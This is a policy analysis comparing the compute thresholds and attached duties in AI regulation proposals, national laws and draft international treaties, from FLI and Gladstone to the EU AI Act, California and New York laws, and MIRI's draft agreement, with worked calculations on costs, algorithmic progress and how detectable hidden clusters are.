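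This argument also conflicts with Larsen's. A safe line has to move down as algorithms improve, but Larsen's rule keeps the line just above the best open model, so it moves up as better ones come out. That makes sense while the best open model is harmless. Once an open model is dangerous, raising the line above it would exempt other models that are equally dangerous, and the fact that people can already download one of them is little reason to exempt the rest. Larsen may have hoped that the law would prevent this by stopping open models from improving, but an American licensing authority would have had little power over the Chinese company that makes Qwen or the Abu Dhabi research institute that makes Falcon.

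### What the line costs when it only triggers registration

When Larsen argued for a wide definition, any model over the line would have come under a licensing authority. One critic warned that the authority would receive thousands of requests about models that had nothing to do with catastrophe, and would either examine them all and become hated or approve them all without looking. Larsen answered that the definition covered the models the authority had power over, not the ones it would restrict. He added that CAIP planned to move to tiers, with only a reporting requirement for the lower ones.

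The medium tier of the 2024 bill largely fulfilled that promise, since it required no permit unless a test score was too high. The tier was also very wide. According to CAIP's *Meta Conducts Limited Safety Testing of Llama 3.1* (2024), Meta's new model, at 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, would have required only pre-registration and basic benchmark tests, because the compute trigger for a full licence application was 10^26. Crossing 10^24 in 2024 therefore had much lighter consequences than becoming "frontier AI" in 2023. It also no longer gave the government the power to refuse permission, which was why Larsen had wanted the line so low.

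Registration at 10^24 FLOP gives officials early notice. In a memo to a federal advisory committee, Larsen (2023) put the growth of compute in advanced training runs at about 4.2 times a year. A developer growing at that rate takes a little over three years to get from 10^24 to 10^26 FLOP. The agency would have that long to learn who the developer was, where it trained its models and how its test scores rose with compute. Starting at 10^25 would cut the time roughly in half. Larsen also saw a significant chance that AI would seriously threaten national security within 3 to 10 years, so the extra year and a half of notice mattered to him. A rich newcomer whose first large run was already at 10^26 FLOP would give the agency none of this notice.

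Zvi, who supported the bill's monitoring and permits, still thought 10^24 was too low, though he did not propose another number in his review. He argued that AI rules might one day have to impose real costs but did not have to yet, and that "going too far too fast will only backfire". *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes the same trade-off. It calls a 10^24 threshold the most cautious option and warns of unnecessary burdens, but also notes that models at 10^25 may already have dangerous capabilities.

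Zvi's objection would be fairly weak if medium-concern status required only registration and monthly tests. A run of 10^24 FLOP cost around $1 million in 2024, and filing a plan and running some standard benchmarks should add little to that. A university or small company would notice the paperwork more than Meta, but could still train and release its model.

The objection is stronger for developers of open-weight models, because a benchmark score of 80% would trigger permit rules that Zvi himself reads as nearly ruling out the release of weights. In 2023 one commenter expected Llama models to pass 80% on MMLU within six months. If the agency's list included MMLU or a test of similar difficulty, many open-weight developers above 10^24 would soon have had to apply for a permit. Their problem comes mostly from the 80% trigger, so harder benchmarks would help them more than a higher compute threshold.

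The burden would also spread to smaller developers over time unless the agency raised the line. The only regular review Zvi describes covers the high-concern thresholds, and it requires the administrator to fix any that are not "adequate". He wanted the review to also cover whether each threshold was still necessary.

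## The lines for higher tiers, from 10^25 to 10^27

CAIP used 10^26 FLOP for its stricter rules, as the compute trigger for a full licence application in 2024 and in its definition of a frontier model in 2025. The number had already appeared on 30 October 2023 in both a presidential order and a proposal by the Future of Life Institute (FLI), and American legislators have used it ever since. The European Union settled on 10^25 a few weeks after the order. Hardly any of these drafters explained their choice, so the best clue is often how the threshold compared with the training compute of models at the time. GPT-4, at an estimated 2.2 × 10^25 FLOP, was above the European line and below the American one.

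### The Future of Life Institute's levels

The Future of Life Institute's *FLI Governance Scorecard and Safety Standards Policy (SSP)* (2023) came out two days before an international AI safety summit in Britain. It takes the idea of four "AI Safety Levels" from a voluntary policy that the AI company Anthropic had published the month before, and attaches legal duties to them.

In the Future of Life Institute's table, level 1 covers systems that pose no meaningful risk of catastrophe, like a chess program, and carries no duties. Level 2 covers systems with early signs of dangerous abilities, such as a model whose instructions for making a bioweapon are still too unreliable to be useful. Neither has a compute threshold. Level 3 starts at 10^26 FLOP and level 4 at 10^27.

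Either compute or capabilities alone can place a system in the upper levels. A system belongs in level 3 if it makes catastrophic misuse substantially more likely than a search engine or textbook would, or if it shows some low-level autonomy. It belongs in level 4 if it could enable artificial general intelligence (AGI), which FLI defined as AI that can perform all economically valuable cognitive tasks as well as human experts.

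At level 3, a national authority must approve a developer's safety plan before training starts. Before release, the developer must estimate the probability of major harm, and authorities in every country where people could use the model must agree that the risk is acceptably low. At level 4, approval must come from an international agency, or from the UN Security Council until that agency exists. The developer must also formally prove that the model meets its specifications, including that it is controllable and that nobody can remove its kill switch.

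FLI gave no reason for the exact figures, but it explained the purpose of the top level. In its view, the benefits most people want, such as better medical diagnosis and self-driving cars, come from commercial AI and do not require AGI. Level 4 was for companies trying to build AGI anyway, and FLI wrote that concern about such efforts "motivates the compute limits in many proposals".

A line with that purpose has to be above every useful commercial product, and 10^27 was about 45 times GPT-4's compute. The Level 3 line, 10^26, was about 4.5 times GPT-4's compute and also above anything on the market. If training runs kept growing by 4.2 times a year, the rate Larsen gave in his 2023 memo, the leading developers would pass 10^26 about a year after GPT-4 and 10^27 in a little under three years. The capability triggers would therefore cover existing models, while the compute triggers would cover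 the larger models of the next few years.

Under one of the capability triggers, a model also reaches level 3 if it counts as a "very capable foundation model" under the EU's AI Act, which was still under negotiation at the time. The final Act has no class of that name. Its nearest equivalent is the class of models with systemic risk, which a model is presumed to belong to if its training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP. On that reading, level 3 would in practice start at a tenth of the threshold in FLI's table.

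FLI's level 2 has no compute threshold, but its duties are heavier than those in CAIP's medium tier. The developer must register its training plans with a national authority, and authorities wherever people can use the model must audit it, with access to its internal workings. In CAIP's medium tier, the developer registers and runs its own tests. A model trained with 10^23 FLOP that showed early signs of dangerous abilities could face government audits in several countries under FLI's policy and no duties under CAIP's bill, even though FLI's lowest compute trigger is a hundred times CAIP's.

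In February 2025 the Future of Life Institute proposed five risk tiers, numbered 0 to 4, and dropped the 10^26 threshold. The first four tiers depend on how many of three properties a system has to a high degree: autonomy, generality and intelligence. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold predicts protein structures and does nothing else, so it has only intelligence. GPT-3 had only generality, because it could attempt almost any text task but did many of them badly. Both are in tier 1, which requires audits before release. OpenAI's o3 was in tier 2, which adds registration before training and numerical limits on risk. Tier 3 is for AGI and requires an approved plan and a formal proof of safety.

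Tier 4 depends only on compute. It covers any system that uses more than 10^27 FLOP for training or more than 10^20 FLOP/s for inference (running the trained model). FLI wanted to prohibit such systems until countries agreed to lift the cap.

One of the main advantages of counting compute is that developers know before training whether they need approval. The new tiers lose this advantage because, below 10^27, the developer and the authority would have to rely on forecasts of what the system could do.

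At 10^27, a requirement for approval had become a ban. The two are similar in practice, because FLI also wrote in 2025 that "we have no idea how to control" AGI, and a developer who could not control a system could hardly prove that it was controllable. The growth of training runs probably mattered more. If the largest runs had grown by 4.2 times a year since GPT-4's release, they would have reached about 3.5 × 10^26 by February 2025. The limit, once 45 times the compute of the strongest model, would then have been only about three times that of the largest run.

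The limit on inference is harder to interpret. Running a model takes about two operations per active parameter for each token, so a model with a trillion active parameters needs 2 × 10^12 FLOP per token:

10^20 FLOP/s ÷ (2 × 10^12 FLOP per token) = 50 million tokens per second

At 50 tokens per second for each user, that is enough for a million conversations at once. FLI did not specify whether the limit applies to each copy of a model or to all copies combined. If it applies to all copies combined, a chatbot could become illegal because too many people were using it at the same time.

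### Gladstone's example tiers

Gladstone AI, a four-person company that briefs American officials on AI, wrote its action plan, *Defense in Depth* (Harris, Harris and Beall, 2024), under a $250,000 contract with the State Department. The plan proposed a Frontier AI Systems Administration with the power to license AI development. The Center for AI Policy (CAIP) gave the agency in its own bill almost the same name. CAIP praised the plan but said it did not agree with every suggestion.

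The plan's summary explains the breakout-time method but gives no FLOP figures for the tiers. The figures below come from Zvi Mowshowitz's review. Tier 2 starts at 10^23 FLOP, Tier 3 at 10^24 and Tier 4 at 10^25. Developers in Tier 2 also have to test their model on MMLU, and a score of 70% moves it into Tier 3.

Gladstone worried about leaks of Tier 3 models because it thought a leak could seriously harm national security, and nobody can recall weights once they are public. It thought Tier 4 models were too dangerous for anyone to develop yet, because the developer might lose control of them. A company could volunteer to follow the Tier 3 rules in return for protection from strict liability, under which it would have to pay for harm even if it had not been careless.

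CAIP's 2024 bill has much the same structure as Gladstone's example, but with higher numbers. In both, developers must test a model once it passes a first compute threshold, and a high enough score moves it to a tier with stricter rules. Gladstone's example sets the first threshold at 10^23 FLOP and the score at 70% on MMLU, while CAIP's bill sets them at 10^24 FLOP and 80% on a list of benchmarks that may have been harder or easier than MMLU. A model also enters the stricter tier if its training compute reaches 10^24 FLOP in Gladstone's example or 10^26 FLOP in CAIP's bill. CAIP may not have derived its numbers from Gladstone's. But based on compute alone, a model trained with 5 × 10^24 FLOP would have been in Gladstone's restricted tier and only in the testing tier of CAIP's bill.

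Sources disagree about where the ban would start. TIME's *U.S. Must Move ‘Decisively’ to Avert ‘Extinction-Level’ Threat From AI* gives an example line just above the compute used for GPT-4 and Google's Gemini, with government permission required above a lower line. GPT-4's training compute was roughly twice 10^25, so a ban from 10^25 would have covered it. Edouard Harris, the plan's lead author, approved of TIME's description in a reply to Mowshowitz but did not correct the 10^25 figure. Either way, the ban would have started close to the compute of the best models of early 2024, much lower than FLI's 10^27.

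Harris's main point was that all the numbers were illustrations of how a regulator could calculate a consistent set of thresholds from the plan's principles. He expected any particular threshold to go out of date quickly. Mowshowitz accepted the correction but thought people would treat the numbers as a proposal anyway. He suggested that authors choose examples they would be willing to adopt.

He would have moved Tier 2 to 10^24 and started Tier 3 no lower than 10^25, but he thought 10^26 more likely in practice, partly because the federal government already used it for reporting. He saw no practical way to stop models as capable as GPT-4 from becoming widely available. He considered 10^27 the lowest realistic line for a ban and expected 10^28. One of his readers calculated that Meta could reach 10^27 within a year by using half of its 350,000 Nvidia H100 chips for a single model.

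Greg Allen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, told TIME he thought the government was extremely unlikely to adopt a ban without some outside shock, because American policy used compute thresholds to require transparency, not to make training illegal.

### 10^26 in American law

The policy Allen described came from President Biden's Executive Order 14110. It required developers to tell the federal government about any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, including how they protected it and how it performed in safety tests. For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, the line was 10^23. Owners of computing clusters also had to report any with a top speed above 10^20 operations per second.

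The order does not explain these figures, which were to apply only until the Commerce Department set its own. The two main figures are consistent with each other. At 40% of its top speed, a cluster at the reporting line would take about 29 days to perform 10^26 operations, so anyone able to train a reportable model within a month would usually have a reportable cluster too. The 10^26 line also excluded existing products, because GPT-4 was below it. Officials would learn about the next generation of models while developers were still training them. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but legislators had already copied the 10^26 figure.

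California's SB 1047 covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost of more than $100 million. At Heim and Koessler's 2024 prices, a run of 10^26 FLOP cost about $70 million, so a model would have needed about 1.4 × 10^26 FLOP to meet both conditions. That figure would have risen as computing got cheaper. The bill originally barred developers from releasing a covered model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Newsom vetoed it in September 2024, objecting that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give people a false sense of security, since smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous.

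A group of U.S. senators led by Mitt Romney proposed a much stronger power at the same threshold, allowing the government to block a model's release. Their *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024* (S. 5616) covers models above 10^26 operations that are either general-purpose or designed for work in biology, chemistry, nuclear technology or cybersecurity. It also adopts, almost word for word, the executive order's threshold for data centres of 10^20 operations per second. A developer would have to test its model with an evaluation designed by a new office in the Commerce Department and notify the office before release. The office could then review the model for up to 90 days and prohibit its release if the developer had not done enough to reduce the risk of chemical, biological, nuclear or cyber attacks. The senators introduced the bill on 19 December 2024, and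 it lapsed when that Congress ended about two weeks later.

California used the 10^26 threshold again in SB 53, which Newsom signed in September 2025. Justine Gluck's *Comparison of California’s SB 53 and New York’s RAISE Act* shows that the new law does not ban risky releases. Any developer that trains a model with more than 10^26 operations must publish a report on the model when it releases it, and must tell the state about critical safety incidents within 15 days. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and follow it. The money test in SB 53 decides only which developers have these extra duties, whereas the one in SB 1047 decided which models the bill covered.

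New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025 with the same two tests as SB 1047, 10^26 operations and $100 million in computing costs. The act banned releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and it exempted universities doing academic research. It also covered smaller models that a developer distilled from a covered model, meaning trained on its outputs, if the smaller model's computing cost exceeded $5 million. At $1 per 10^18 FLOP, this sets the threshold for distilled models at about 5 × 10^24 FLOP, a twentieth of the main one.

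New York's governor signed the act in December 2025, with agreed amendments that brought it closer to California's. The amended version, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, keeps the 10^26 threshold but applies its main duties only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. They must publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours. A specialist laboratory that spent $150 million on a single training run and had hardly any sales would have been subject to the 2025 version, but the amended version would exempt it from those duties.

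The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a U.S. House bill under Representative Jay Obernolte's name, also uses 10^26. The text, dated 22 July 2026, repeats much of SB 53, including its definition of a foundation model and its rule for counting operations, which covers the original training run and any later fine-tuning or reinforcement learning. If one company trains an open-weight model with 9 × 10^25 operations and another adds 2 × 10^25 of reinforcement learning, the total is 1.1 × 10^26. The second company then apparently becomes a frontier developer, although it performed less than a fifth of the operations.

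The duties under the federal bill depend on the developer's size:

- Every developer above 10^26 operations must publish a report on each new model and report safety incidents.
- A large developer has had revenue above $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development over the previous 36 months. It must also register, publish a safety framework and pay for an annual audit of whether it follows that framework.
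- A very large developer has had revenue above $5 billion and spent at least $10 billion over the same period. It must also hire a government-licensed organisation to assess whether its safeguards are adequate, with reports at least every six months.

The FRONTIER Act counts spending over 36 months, whereas CAIP's $1 billion exemption didn't specify a period. A company that spends $300 million a year on AI development reaches $900 million in 36 months, so it never becomes a large developer under the Act.

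The federal bill would let the Commerce Secretary order any developer above 10^26, regardless of size, to stop training, releasing or even internally using a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. It would not require a permit to train or release a model, so officials would have to notice a dangerous project and justify stopping it. In a permit system, the developer has to persuade officials before starting.

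### 10^25 in Europe

The EU's negotiators reached agreement on the AI Act in December 2023, about six weeks after Biden's order. Their line of 10^25 FLOP is a tenth of the order's and has a different purpose. The Act presumes that a model above the line has "high-impact capabilities", which it defines as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. A line with that purpose should be near the top of the field, and 10^25 was a little under half of GPT-4's estimated compute. The negotiators may not have reasoned this way, but their rules could apply to the best model already on the market, while the American order could apply only to later models.

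The developer of a model above the line must notify the European Commission, evaluate the model, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. These duties are heavier than those in Biden's order, which mainly required developers to provide information. They do not require the developer to get permission to train or release the model.

By the time anyone had to comply with the 10^25 line, it was much lower relative to the largest training runs than when negotiators chose it. The duties applied from August 2025, about 20 months after the agreement. At growth of 4.2 times a year, the compute of the largest runs would have increased about elevenfold in that time, so 10^25 was then about as far below them as 10^24 had been when the line was chosen.

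Erben and colleagues, who advised the Commission in 2025, recommended using compute thresholds to pick out the 10 to 20 most advanced models. They thought it would be harder to make a threshold track a fixed level of capability as algorithms improve. Their advice gives the Commission a rule for updating the threshold, which has to rise as developers train larger models. But a model could then leave the strictest class because stronger ones had overtaken it, even if it was just as dangerous as before.

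ControlAI, a campaign group that wants to prevent the development of superintelligent AI, proposed a much heavier duty at 10^25 for Britain. Developers would need a licence before training any model above that line. To get one, they would have to present detailed plans for reducing risks, including procedures for shutting down a system whose risks proved unacceptable.

### The same number with different duties

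The table puts these instruments in order of date. "Operations" includes both integer and floating-point operations, where the text makes that distinction.

| Instrument | Date | Line | What counts | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Future of Life Institute, safety levels | October 2023 | 10^26; 10^27 | FLOP, with no detailed counting rule | National approval of the safety plan; international approval and formal proof |
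| Executive Order 14110 | October 2023, revoked January 2025 | 10^26 | Operations used in training | Report to the federal government |
| EU AI Act | Agreed December 2023 | 10^25 | Cumulative training compute, including fine-tuning | Notify, evaluate, reduce risks, report incidents |
| Gladstone's example, from Mowshowitz | February 2024 | 10^23; 10^24; 10^25 | FLOP | Check the MMLU score; restrictions on training and release; ban |
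| SB 1047, California | Vetoed September 2024 | 10^26 and $100 million | Training operations and their cost | Safety duties; originally a ban on unreasonably risky releases |
| S. 5616, US Senate | December 2024, lapsed | 10^26 | Total operations used in training | Evaluation and possible review; government may prohibit release |
| Future of Life Institute, risk tiers | February 2025 | 10^27, or 10^20 FLOP/s for inference | Training total, or running speed | Ban until countries agree to lift it |
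| ControlAI, UK proposal | 2025 or later | 10^25 | Training compute | Licence before training |
| RAISE Act, New York, as passed | June 2025 | 10^26 and $100 million | Training operations and computing cost | Safety protocol, incident reports, ban on unreasonably risky releases |
| SB 53, California | September 2025 | 10^26 | Original training and later modifications | Public reports; risk framework if revenue exceeds $500 million |
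| RAISE Act, New York, as amended | Takes effect January 2027 | 10^26 | Training operations | Safety framework and incident reports if revenue exceeds $500 million |
| FRONTIER Act, US House | July 2026 | 10^26 | Original training and later modifications | Reports; audits for larger developers; emergency orders |

ControlAI's proposal and the EU's law use the same threshold but are not equally strict, because a developer would need permission only under ControlAI's proposal. Gladstone's example would forbid the model. The rules differ about as much at 10^26. California requires developers to publish information, S. 5616 would have let the government block the release, and FLI's 2023 policy would have required an approved plan before the developer could start.

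A hypothetical young company plans a training run of 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP. It expects to pay $120 million for the computing, has revenue of $80 million a year, and has spent $400 million on AI development in the past three years. Biden's order would have required it to report the run. California would require it to publish a report on the model. New York's 2025 text would have required it to follow a safety protocol, but the amended text would exempt it from the main duties. The 2026 federal bill would treat it as an ordinary frontier developer and would not require audits. If it sold the model in Europe, it would also have to carry out the EU's evaluations.

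Under the advocates' proposals, the same company might not be allowed to start training. It would need a national authority's approval under FLI's 2023 policy and a licence under ControlAI's, and under Gladstone's example nobody could lawfully train the model. Under FLI's 2025 tiers, the requirements before training might be light or heavy, because below 10^27 they depend on the abilities the model turns out to have.

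A draft with a higher compute threshold can also have stricter rules. The lowest threshold in CAIP's 2024 bill was 10^24 FLOP, a hundredth of FLI's 10^26. For a model trained with 5 × 10^25 FLOP that did badly on CAIP's listed benchmarks and was well behind the frontier, CAIP would have required registration and monthly tests. If the same model showed early signs of dangerous abilities, FLI would have required registration and government audits, even though it was below FLI's compute threshold. The two drafts are easier to compare by when a developer needs someone else's consent, for which both set the compute trigger at 10^26.

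### Which way the numbers can move

Several of these drafts allow the thresholds to change. FLI's 2023 policy would let the international agency lower its thresholds as algorithms improve. Under Gladstone's plan, TIME reported, the agency could raise the limit once developers had good evidence that the most advanced systems were safe, or lower it if existing models turned out to have dangerous abilities. The plan also raised the possibility of blocking the publication of research that makes algorithms more efficient, so that the limit would not need to be lowered as soon. The plan acknowledged that this might be unworkable and might harm American companies.

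Under S. 5616, Congress would decide whether to change the definition of a covered model. The Commerce Secretary would recommend changes at least every two years, based on what AI systems could contribute to chemical, biological, nuclear or cyber attacks. In the EU, the Commission can update its threshold as technology develops. An analysis on artificialintelligenceact.eu urges it to do so, to explore thresholds based on capabilities, and to give developers a fast, reliable way to contest the presumption that their model poses systemic risk. In comments on a draft report for California, LawAI, a research group that works on AI law, argued that governments draw such lines in every other field even though risk does not rise suddenly when a model passes a particular number, and that compute thresholds will need regular revision as hardware and algorithms improve.

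Under the FRONTIER Act, a Commerce Department official would review the 10^26 line at least every two years and could raise it but not lower it. The official is supposed to take better algorithms into account and set the line so that it covers the models that pose catastrophic risks and no others. But better algorithms are mainly a reason to lower a line. One of Mowshowitz's readers predicted in 2024 that regulators would almost never lower a compute threshold.

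If researchers discovered that a model trained with 3 × 10^25 operations could seriously help someone make a biological weapon, Congress would have to pass another law, since the official could not lower the line to include the model. The Commerce Secretary could not use the emergency power against it either, because that power applies only to frontier models, which the bill defines as models above 10^26.

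## The much lower lines in treaty proposals

Most of the national bills and laws set their main thresholds at 10^25 or 10^26 FLOP, but advocates who draft international agreements usually start lower. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviewed the proposals published since 2023 and found thresholds of 10^21, 10^23, 10^24 and 10^25 FLOP. These thresholds are hard to compare because some trigger a ban and others only regulation.

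### What each number would trigger

The lowest figure comes from *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), a draft treaty by Andrea Miotti, then at the AI company Conjecture. It sets a "Danger Threshold" at 10^21 FLOP, above which countries would have to regulate developers, for example through outside audits and risk assessments. The ban starts at 10^24 FLOP, a thousand times higher. Countries would also have to explicitly prohibit human-level AI and superintelligence, however little compute they took to build.

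Scholefield and colleagues attribute the 10^23 figure to Tolga Bilge's Treaty on Artificial Intelligence Safety and Cooperation. The treaty would allow only a joint international laboratory to develop models above that threshold, and would prohibit anyone from developing models above 2.5 × 10^25. The upper limit is slightly more than GPT-4's estimated compute, so the laboratory could build a model of GPT-4's size but not a much larger one.

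Robert Trager and colleagues made a milder proposal, with a threshold of 10^24 FLOP. A company would need a licence to train a model above the threshold, and cloud providers could turn away companies without one.

The 10^25 figure belongs to PauseAI (2024), a campaign group. It would allow training beyond GPT-4's level only if the developer could guarantee safety, which the group thinks may never be possible. A model passes that level if it has more than 10^12 parameters, uses more than 10^25 FLOP, or is expected to be more capable than GPT-4. But PauseAI also wants an international agency to approve training runs above a much smaller size, and its example is 1 billion parameters. With 1 trillion tokens of text, such a model takes very little compute:

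6 × 1 billion × 1 trillion = 6 × 10^21 FLOP

The group with the highest number in the review might therefore require approval for models below 10^22.

Some treaty drafts have much higher lines. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) lists two that ban training only above 10^27 and regulate it from 10^25. One is *A Narrow Path*, which Miotti and Bilge wrote with two others after drafting their own treaties. The other is *Keep the Future Human* (2023), by Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute. Its 2025 version would require developers to register training runs above 10^25. Aguirre's limit is somewhat stricter than it looks, because if a model is trained on a larger model's outputs, the larger model's compute also counts toward its total.

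| Proposal | Where oversight starts | Where the ban starts |
|---|---|---|
| Miotti, 2023 | 10^21 | 10^24 |
| Treaty on AI Safety and Cooperation | 10^23, joint laboratory only | 2.5 × 10^25 |
| Trager and colleagues | 10^24, licence | No compute ban listed |
| PauseAI, 2024 | Approval above, for example, 1 billion parameters | 10^25, unless safety is guaranteed |
| MIRI, 2025 | 10^22, approval and monitoring | 10^24 |
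| *A Narrow Path* | 10^25, licence | 10^27 |
| Aguirre, 2025 version | 10^25, registration | 10^27 |

### Why treaty drafters go lower

National proposals tend to start from how many developers a government can supervise. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) describes 10^26 as the emerging standard for extra scrutiny, and predicts that it will rise so that it keeps affecting only a few companies, once or twice a year. Drafters of a ban want to stop anyone, anywhere, from building a dangerous system even once, so they have to set the threshold below the compute such a system would need, not just near the most that developers use.

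A ban is also less burdensome if it has an exception. *Taking control*, the 2023 policy paper that recommended a cap of 10^24, would let an international consortium work above the cap. It puts the cap at "around the size of ChatGPT". It argues that a limit set too high could let someone build human-level AI outside the consortium, while one set too low would only delay some safe work.

The drafts with bans at 10^24 and 10^27 probably differ most over whether officials can tell a safe project from a dangerous one. If officials can, a licence is enough for models between those thresholds. MIRI's researchers think nobody, including regulators, knows how to make very advanced AI safe, so they don't want to rely on licences for large models.

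### MIRI's draft agreement

MIRI has explained its numbers in more detail than the other drafters. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, propose a coalition led by the United States and China that would halt progress towards superintelligence, possibly for decades. The rules for a training run depend on its compute:

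- Below 10^22 FLOP, developers need no approval.
- Between 10^22 and 10^24, the developer must report the run in advance, submit its code and give officials supervised access to its data. American and Chinese inspectors at the site must both approve the run in writing, and it may use only techniques on an approved list.
- Above 10^24, training is illegal.
- For models that existed before the agreement, further training is illegal above 10^23.

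A related draft, *Article IV*, which accompanies the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, has the same thresholds. Under Scher and colleagues' draft, either inspector could block a run by not signing, but under *Article IV* a developer who hears nothing for 30 days may go ahead unless the agency has extended the deadline.

### Uncertainty about where danger begins

MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* begins by acknowledging that nobody knows how much compute it takes to train a superintelligence, or an AI that can do AI research by itself. MIRI would rather limit capabilities directly, but developers learn what a model can do only after training it, which might be too late.

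Scaling laws predict a model's loss (how badly it predicts text), but someone still has to work out which loss corresponds to which dangerous ability. They also assume that algorithms and data quality stay the same, but both were improving quickly in 2025.

MIRI therefore describes its thresholds as gambles. One is that 10^24 FLOP is not enough to build a superintelligence with the algorithms and data that exist when the agreement starts. The other is that 10^22 FLOP is not enough even with better methods that people develop illegally afterwards, since nobody would check runs below that line.

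### Unequal costs

Setting the limit too low would deprive the world of useful AI, but setting it too high could result in human extinction. MIRI compares the choice to driving through fog towards a cliff at an unknown distance, where the right decision is to brake.

The argument can be written as an inequality. Suppose that raising the limit tenfold brings benefits worth B, and adds Δp to the probability of a catastrophe that costs L. Raising it is worthwhile only if

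B > Δp × L

If L is 10,000 times B, an added risk (Δp) of more than 1 in 10,000 is enough to rule out the higher limit. This argument will persuade people who think extinction from AI is a real possibility, but not those who put Δp near zero.

The inequality doesn't justify 10^24 specifically, though, because it would also favour 10^23 over 10^24, and 10^22 over 10^23, until the added risk became negligible. Experience with existing models sets the lower limit. By mid-2025, according to Scher and colleagues, between 50 and 100 models had been trained with more than 10^24 FLOP, and MIRI did not consider even the frontier models dangerous in the relevant sense.

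That experience could also support a higher limit. One reader pointed out that the largest training runs had reached about 5 × 10^26 FLOP without causing a catastrophe. MIRI argues for staying well below that level because the frontier may be close to dangerous abilities. AI companies had begun to say that they could not rule out their models substantially helping novices to develop biological or chemical weapons, and there were anecdotes of AI speeding up research inside the companies. This is a reason for some safety margin, but a negotiator couldn't use it to decide between a factor of 50 and a factor of 500.

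### Algorithmic progress before and after the start

Part of the margin is for the time it takes to negotiate. MIRI imagined the agreement taking effect one to two years later, and used an estimate that the compute needed for a given capability falls about threefold a year. After two years, a run of 10^24 FLOP would do what had taken 9 × 10^24:

10^24 × 3² = 9 × 10^24

Two near-frontier models of 2025, DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, used about 4 × 10^24 and 5 × 10^24 FLOP. If the compute needed to match a given model falls about threefold a year, a developer could match them within the 10^24 limit after about 15 to 18 months. The limit would therefore be much less restrictive by the time it became law than it looks next to the models of 2025. MIRI suspected that the real rate was faster, which would loosen the limit further.

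The same trend would undermine the agreement after it took effect. Finke (2026) notes in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* that a cap on compute would not by itself pause AI, because developers would keep improving their data and algorithms. If those improvements made training three times as efficient each year, a run of 10^24 FLOP would in a little over four years match a run of 10^26 FLOP from when the agreement began.

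Miotti proposed reviewing the limits at least once a year and expected to lower them. Scher and colleagues would also ban research that makes training more efficient, and inspectors would use the list of approved techniques to catch anyone using new methods. They worry about sudden jumps in efficiency as well as steady progress, and cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind modern language models, alone cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2.

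The proposal acknowledges that its ban on research is controversial. The ban would make the agreement much more intrusive, because governments would have to monitor what perhaps tens of thousands of people are working on, whereas a compute limit requires inspectors to watch data centres. Without the ban, the compute thresholds would have to fall continually. The agency's director could lower the thresholds immediately in an emergency, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the United States and China both agreed to keep it.

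The limits could eventually rise. MIRI's suggested conditions for raising them include an alignment field with years of successful work and a consensus that its methods would work on superintelligence. Finke thinks countries would be more willing to join if they could see a way out. He recommends a fixed initial period during which a new organisation works out when AI development would be safe, with a right for countries to withdraw in extraordinary circumstances.

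### What would stay legal

MIRI's agreement would let people keep using every model that existed when it began, including those trained with far more than 10^24 FLOP. MIRI cites the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 as a precedent for a cap below what countries already have, though that treaty required navies to scrap existing warships.

Small projects would also continue. The 1-billion-parameter model above, at 6 × 10^21 FLOP, would not need approval, though GPT-3, at about 3 × 10^23 FLOP, would. The agency could make exceptions for activities such as self-driving cars, medical technology and safety evaluations, and an exception could even allow a supervised run above 10^24 FLOP.

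The limit on further training could make an ordinary round of fine-tuning illegal for any model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP, since fine-tuning typically uses 1% of a model's training compute. Scher and colleagues intend something like this. They accept that nobody can recall models whose weights are public, but think governments could prevent large modifications to them.

The main loss would be new general-purpose models that are better than existing ones. A much better medical assistant, for example, would have to come from an existing model, a small new one, or one allowed under an exception.

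### Sixteen chips and two years

Companies and individuals could keep up to 16 Nvidia H100 chips, or the equivalent, outside monitored facilities. Sixteen of them cost around $500,000 in 2025. If they run at 50% of their top speed in an 8-bit number format, each performs about 9.9 × 10^14 FLOP/s:

16 × 9.9 × 10^14 ≈ 1.58 × 10^16 FLOP/s

10^24 ÷ (1.58 × 10^16) ≈ 6.3 × 10^7 seconds, or about 730 days

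The same cluster would reach 10^22 FLOP in 7.3 days. Each run would take twice as long with 16-bit numbers, which the cluster processes at half the speed. The owner of a small legal cluster could therefore break the reporting rule within a week or two, but would need at least two years to break the ban. MIRI says a run that long would be unprecedented and "might be detected".

The harder problem is detecting a hidden cluster larger than the rules allow. Koopmanschap and Barten studied how small a facility must be to escape outside detection. A facility with 10,000 H100s draws about 10 megawatts and needs distinctive cooling equipment that satellites can usually spot. With 1,000 H100s, its cooling looks like that of a hospital or hotel, and a cluster of 100 fits in a 12-metre container. The table assumes the same speed per chip as the calculation above.

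| H100 chips | Time to 10^24 FLOP | Time to 10^26 FLOP | How visible the site is, if nobody is hiding it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 2 years | 200 years | No monitoring required |
| 100 | 4 months | 32 years | Fits in a shipping container |
| 1,000 | 12 days | 3 years | Resembles an ordinary commercial building |
| 10,000 | 28 hours | 4 months | Satellites can usually find it |

A ban at 10^26 is therefore much easier to enforce than one at 10^24. A country could break the lower limit in four months with hardware that fits in a container, but breaking the higher one within a few months would require a site that satellites can usually find.

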